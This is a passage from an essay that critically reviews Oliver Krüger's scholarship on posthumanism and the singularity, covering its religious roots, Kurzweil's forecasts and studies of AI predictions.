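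His economic criticism is stronger. Posthumanists say little about who will pay for the machines, and they assume that technical progress leads to equality when it could equally bring more exploitation. The problem is especially serious for uploaded people, who would need electricity, repairs and hardware. Whoever owned the computer could slow them down, copy them or end the simulation. Ettinger, at least, wrote that "immortality costs money" and advised his readers to earn and save.

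This leads to the political criticism that posthumanists admire a world that experts can calculate and steer, which leaves little for voters to decide. According to Prohl, Krüger thinks that such visions weaken democracy and rights and provide large digital companies with an ideological blueprint. She notes that prominent critics of the AI industry say much the same. She also suspects that posthumanist values have shaped the industry itself, but adds that this needs better evidence. A company can collect data and seek control for profit without sharing posthumanist beliefs about the future.

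### Is posthumanism a religion?

The word "transhumanism" has a religious past. Krüger follows Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak, who found that the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall used it before the biologist Julian Huxley, whom many transhumanists credit with coining it. In 1940 Lighthall wrote of "Paul's Transhumanism", meaning the apostle's hope for things no eye has seen, and connected it with Dante's *trasumanar*, a verb for rising beyond the human in paradise.

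Krüger argues that leading transhumanists have since constructed a respectable secular ancestry that includes Enlightenment philosophers and British scientists, and have systematically left out the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. This is partly fair, since More and the sociologist James Hughes don't list Teilhard. Bostrom does mention him, but only to say that his ideas never caught on among transhumanists. Krüger finds Teilhard's influence mainly in Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil, whom he classes as posthumanists rather than transhumanists, so Bostrom could be largely right by Krüger's own distinction.

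Krüger nevertheless declines to call posthumanism a religion, because posthumanist writers differ too much from each other and technology is too central to their hopes. In keeping with his relational approach, he asks instead how they use religion. He concludes that they keep the Christian story of salvation but give Christ little part in it, which lets them appeal to both religious and secular audiences.

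Prohl thinks Krüger ends up debating the label "religion" anyway and might as well use it. She defines religion as imagined worlds that assume something otherworldly and draw their authority from it. In her view, superintelligence, a collective superhuman mind and Tipler's final union with God all fit this definition. She also thinks the label could help explain why people have offered surprisingly little resistance to these visions, and suggests that their religious roots protect them from criticism.

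Her definition suits Tipler, who says outright that the end of the universe is God. It suits Minsky much less, since a machine that engineers hope to build is in this world, however clever it is. Krüger had this variety in mind. As she says herself, her explanation of the weak resistance is a conjecture, and a simpler explanation would be that the products are useful. Religious roots don't reliably protect an idea either, since secular critics often attack posthumanism by calling it a religion. Krüger's account of the double audience explains much of the same appeal without requiring a definition of religion.

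Perez and van Rijn agree with Krüger about the label and don't consider the question very important. (Van Rijn has since joined Krüger's project on alternative histories.) They do regret that Krüger removed much of his 2004 discussion of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in 2019 to reach readers outside his discipline. Luhmann held that modern society consists of separate systems, such as science and religion, each with its own task. Krüger had used posthumanism to challenge this view, since a physicist who calculates the resurrection of the dead is hard to fit into it. The reviewers would like scholars to take up the discussion again, for instance by comparing posthumanism with Raëlism, whose followers believe that extraterrestrial scientists created life on earth.

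Judith Bodendörfer (2022) reviewed the English edition in the journal *Religion*. The theological catalogue IxTheo files her review under philosophy and criticism of religion and under medical ethics.

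## The singularity as a cultural idea

Moravec described uploading as a procedure that engineers could work out, whereas believers in the singularity can leave the engineering to a superhuman machine. Krüger has written two articles on where this expectation came from. In the first, from 2021, Krüger concluded that the singularity is "a cultural rather than a technological idea". In the second, *The future never dies* (2024), Krüger used much of the same material to explain why religious and secular pictures of the future persist side by side.

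### Two kinds of singularity

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. In 1970 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose studied singularities in space and time. The Big Bang was one, and another forms inside a black hole, where matter collapses to a point and the curvature of space becomes infinite.

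Frank Tipler places another singularity at the end of time. In 1986 he and the cosmologist John Barrow considered a closed universe, which stops expanding and then collapses, and equated its final singularity with the Omega Point, Teilhard's name for the final union of all life with God. Tipler holds that the universe needs an observer at its end and that humans are the only intelligent life in it, so their descendants must last until then. He argues that flesh can't survive that long, so life must move into computers and spread through space. As the universe collapses, the rate of computing would rise without limit, and Tipler expects everyone who has ever lived to be resurrected. He treats the arrival of superhuman AI as a small but necessary step toward this ending, and in 2013 he expected such AI within the century.

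According to Krüger, Tipler considers it mathematically proven that the universe is closed and that humans are alone in it. But only observation could establish either claim. Since 1998 astronomers have found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a final collapse unlikely.

In 1958 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism for this in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence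 explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

Krüger's quotation from Good omits the end of the sentence, where Good adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Without this condition, Good sounds more like a prophet of salvation than he was. But he did open the essay by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine soon, so Krüger has a point about the tone.

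The science fiction author Vernor Vinge connected the two singularities in 1983, when he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence with the centre of a black hole. In 1993 he told a NASA symposium that the means to create it would exist within thirty years. He named four routes: computers, networks that become conscious, links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of humans. Vinge held that what came afterwards would be unknowable, just as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon. In 1999 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the prediction into a programme, in which "Singularitarians" were to work towards superhuman intelligence and ensure that everyone shared in the benefits.

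Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous and gave it a date. In 1990 he expected a computer to become conscious sometime between 2020 and 2070. In 1999 he wrote that humans and machines would have merged by 2099. In 2005 he set the singularity for 2045 and predicted that the artificial intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Krüger sees him as a prophet whose promises keep growing and whose date of salvation is now half a century earlier. But the three books date different events, and Kurzweil has been much more consistent about the forecast that is easiest to check. As *Machines of Loving Grace* notes, he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which an AI will do everything a human can.

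### A singularity without a singular point

Kurzweil's forecast doesn't contain a singularity in the mathematical sense. A quantity that doubles every two years, as computing power does under Moore's law, becomes enormous but always stays finite. It would reach infinity on a particular day only if the doubling time kept shrinking fast enough.

Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist and researcher at Oxford, compared models of the singularity in a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More 2013). In one of them, by Moravec, computer speed V depends on the world's knowledge X, with V = e^X. If people add knowledge at a constant rate, X grows linearly with time and V grows exponentially, which is ordinary Moore's law. If the computers themselves produce the knowledge, X grows at a rate equal to V. The solution is then X = log(−1/t), where time t is negative before the singularity, and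 X goes to infinity as t approaches zero.

When Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed this model in 1999, Kurzweil thought it too strong. He preferred growth in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed very unlikely. His preferred curve is also finite at every date, so 2045 is a threshold he chose rather than a point where the curve breaks down. This supports Krüger's view that the word "singularity" owes much of its appeal to black holes and the stories people tell about them. It doesn't make the forecast less likely, since a machine far more intelligent than people would change their lives whether or not a graph went to infinity.

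### Progress, the frontier and salvation

Krüger finds three older sources for the idea, one of which is the law of progress proposed by Enlightenment philosophers. Bernard de Fontenelle thought progress was certain because each generation learns from the knowledge and mistakes of the one before. The historian Edward Gibbon added acceleration, describing progress as very slow at first and then gathering "redoubled velocity". According to Krüger, acceleration gave supporters reason to believe because they could expect to see the benefits in their own lifetimes and to have helped bring them about. This is his most convincing parallel, since Gibbon and Kurzweil make nearly the same claim about how progress accelerates through history.

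The second source is the American frontier. For the Puritans it separated the Christian world from the wilderness, and in the 1840s it became the line that Americans believed they were destined, as a chosen people, to push west. Once the land had run out, science took its place. In 1945 the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush called his report on research policy *Science – the Endless Frontier*. Krüger points out that Kurzweil's singularity would end the search for knowledge exactly a century later. That looks like a coincidence, because Kurzweil based his date on computing power. The frontier also can't explain why Good, who was British, produced the central argument. It better explains why the singularity became a popular idea in the United States, where *Star Trek* had already made space "the final frontier".

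The third source is the Christian history of salvation. The scholar of religion Ernst Benz argued that Christians who expected the end felt time speeding up. Columbus, for example, wanted to win what he took to be India for Christ before it was too late. Krüger adds that the Book of Revelation lists signs of the approaching end, much as Kurzweil lists milestones on the way to 2045. He also compares Kurzweil's stages of evolution with Teilhard's. It is weak evidence of influence that both begin with matter, life and mind, since almost any history of the universe would list these in the same order. Kurzweil's final stage is better evidence, because he expects intelligence to fill the universe and become something like God, an idea unlikely to have come from biology.

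Krüger distinguishes the singularity, which offers immortality to everyone, from Christian and Jewish tradition, in which God judges who deserves salvation. Kurzweil grew up as a Unitarian, and Unitarian Universalists taught that everyone would be saved, but Krüger considers this of little importance because the other posthumanists, who did not have that upbringing, promise the same.

Yudkowsky's later career is harder to fit into a history of salvation. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped the promise of salvation, becoming one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. Krüger could reply that destruction is as much a biblical theme as salvation. But if both hope and fear about superintelligence count as signs of Christian influence, it is hard to imagine a view of it that wouldn't.

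### Why origins don't settle the question

In the 2021 article Krüger states that he isn't evaluating whether the singularity is technically feasible. He then calls it cultural "rather than" technological, and ends by saying that a character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* had already summed up his conclusions by calling the singularity "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". In doing so, he judges the question he said he would set aside. An idea can be both cultural and technological. For example, the wish to fly is ancient and full of religious imagery, but people still built aeroplanes that work.

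The Big Bang is an even closer example. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Most of them accepted a hot, dense beginning after radio astronomers detected its leftover radiation in the 1960s, evidence that had nothing to do with Lemaître's religion.

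The origins of a forecast matter when it rests mainly on the forecaster's judgement. If people choose a date for the singularity because they want to live to see it, the date reflects their hopes rather than anything about computers. Krüger offers evidence of this motive. This evidence is the only part of his argument that could make the history of the idea a reason to doubt it.

### Do forecasters save themselves?

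Krüger first draws on Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. In a 1993 talk at a festival in Linz, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she reportedly showed that her colleagues expected to upload their minds at about the time they would turn 70. Krüger takes this from a book by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The writer Kevin Kelly (2007) quotes the same passage in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on The Technium, and adds that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. Her text in the festival's programme, *Building Artificial Creatures* (Maes 1993), is about animated animals that respond to gestures, so her finding is known only from secondhand accounts.

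Kelly collected new predictions of the singularity and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, generously assuming that everyone lives to 100. Krüger's own examples also fit badly with the idea that forecasters time the singularity to save themselves. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045. Krüger also reports that Moravec and Marvin Minsky came to expect superhuman AI no earlier than 2050, when Moravec would be at least 101 and Minsky at least 122.

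Krüger's second source is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which he describes as an analysis of 257 dated predictions. The study covered 257 predictions of all kinds, but only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's estimated death, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence doesn't support Maes's pattern. Krüger discusses their study directly after Maes's talk but doesn't mention this result.

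The test isn't decisive against Maes, because human-level AI doesn't make anyone immortal. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the pattern may still hold for predictions of uploading and the singularity, which might make people immortal. If it held for AI, older forecasters, who have less time left, should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait is only −0.017. Counting the forecasts that fall within the forecaster's lifetime would prove little, because a 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years will probably be alive then, whatever the reason for the prediction.

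Krüger also repeats the study's finding that most forecasters, expert or not, expect AI in 15 to 20 years. But only 21 of the 62 forecasts classed as expert, and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert, fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, which is about a third of the total. He also repeats the finding that experts and non-experts forecast alike. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet. The column that seemed to identify experts recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, so some people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction five years before Krüger's article, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by profession.

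| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The numbers are small, but the groups clearly differ. Some tendency to expect AI in about two decades remains, and Krüger is right that such a date is convenient, because it is close enough to attract money and far enough away to be safe. But the tendency is not the same for everyone, and there is little evidence that fear of death causes it.

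### Two claims in late 2026

Krüger also wrote in 2021 that every post- and transhumanist thinker except Kurzweil had toned down or postponed their predictions, and he joked about a "Law of Increasing Disappointment". His observation described Minsky and Moravec well, but by late 2026 rapid progress in AI had led some forecasters to bring their dates forward, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 was no longer eccentric. Others still expected a wait of a decade or more.

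In 2024 Krüger predicted that the idea of one universal AI would soon seem outdated, because companies and governments would build many systems for their own commercial and political purposes. He was right about the number of systems, since American and Chinese companies now sell competing models. But a single leading model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, so an AI can be universal without being the only one. Good's argument doesn't depend on a single machine either. In 1962 Good imagined rival Russian and American machines that might later merge into a world government.

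### Three views of the future

The 2024 article starts from an old dispute about the origins of the modern belief in progress. The philosopher Karl Löwith saw this belief as Christian hope in a secular form, while Hans Blumenberg thought it had developed independently. Krüger objects that both separate progress from providence too sharply. The eighteenth-century English chemist and minister Joseph Priestley, for example, believed that scientists were carrying out God's plan.

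Krüger therefore distinguishes three views of the future that have existed since then. One is secular, and his example is Nick Bostrom. Another is traditionally religious, represented by the theologian Oliver Dürr. The third reconciles science and religion, and its proponents include Tipler, Kurzweil, liberal theologians such as Ron Cole-Turner, and Christian, Mormon and Buddhist transhumanists. To explain why all three persist, he borrows the term "multiple temporalities" from the historian Helge Jordheim. It means that several understandings of historical time coexist, so secular time never simply replaces religious time.

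In keeping with his relational approach, Krüger argues that the three survive by defining themselves against each other. A secular transhumanist looks more scientific by rejecting Kurzweil's spiritual side, and a theologian can make Christian hope clearer by calling the transhumanist version a fake. Both need a sharp boundary, so they ignore the people in the middle. Failed or vague predictions don't end the contest, because the future can always be reinterpreted.

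According to Krüger, Dürr traces transhumanism through Julian Huxley, Fereidoun Esfandiary and Max More, all critics of religion. He leaves out Tipler, passes over Kurzweil's religious allusions, and then describes transhumanism as "pseudo-eschatology", a false doctrine of the last things. This history is lopsided, but Dürr's theological judgement doesn't depend on it. A fake has to resemble the original, so he could accept every borrowing that Krüger finds and still say that Christians hope for a gift from God and not for a product. Krüger's own point about divine judgement shows that this difference is real.

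Bostrom fits the scheme less well. Krüger presents him, More and the writer Damien Broderick as secular transhumanists who reject the singularity for its religious overtones. All three took part in a 1998 discussion, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, which More and Vita-More later reprinted. Bostrom wrote there that he was "in close agreement with much of what Vinge has said". He separated three meanings of the word: extremely fast technological development, superhuman AI, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. He objected only to including the third meaning in the definition, because it tends "to create a mental block". If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make that world better. This objection is practical and doesn't mention religion. Bostrom's distinction also weakens Krüger's argument, since much of the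 mystery Krüger compares with religion belongs to the third meaning, while Good's argument is about the second.

Krüger misreads Broderick as well. A passage comparing talk of unpredictability with "the Will of God" is by Sandberg, whom Broderick was quoting. Broderick himself applies the words "crypto-mystical" and "pseudo-religious" only to the version of the singularity in which humans turn into something unknowable. Krüger also quotes More attacking the mixture of technological utopia and Christian apocalypse. But in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More says that Kurzweil "has brought a delightful clarity to many transhumanist issues". More could have valued the forecasts and disliked the apocalyptic tone without contradicting himself, but that isn't a simple conflict between secular and spiritual camps.

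Krüger claims that admitting the mixture of religion and science would go against the participants' interests. Yet the novelist David Brin admitted it in the same 1998 discussion. He placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence, warned readers to keep that history in mind, and then said he thought a singularity was highly likely. The relational account fits Sandberg, who did use religion as an example of how not to think. It explains much less about Brin, or about Bostrom, whose argument does not depend on what theologians have written about machines.

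Krüger's advice that scholars examine their own assumptions also applies to this article, which ends by repeating Stross's joke and calling the utopia of the singularity "nothing else than" recycled religion. Dürr and the secular transhumanists draw similar boundaries.
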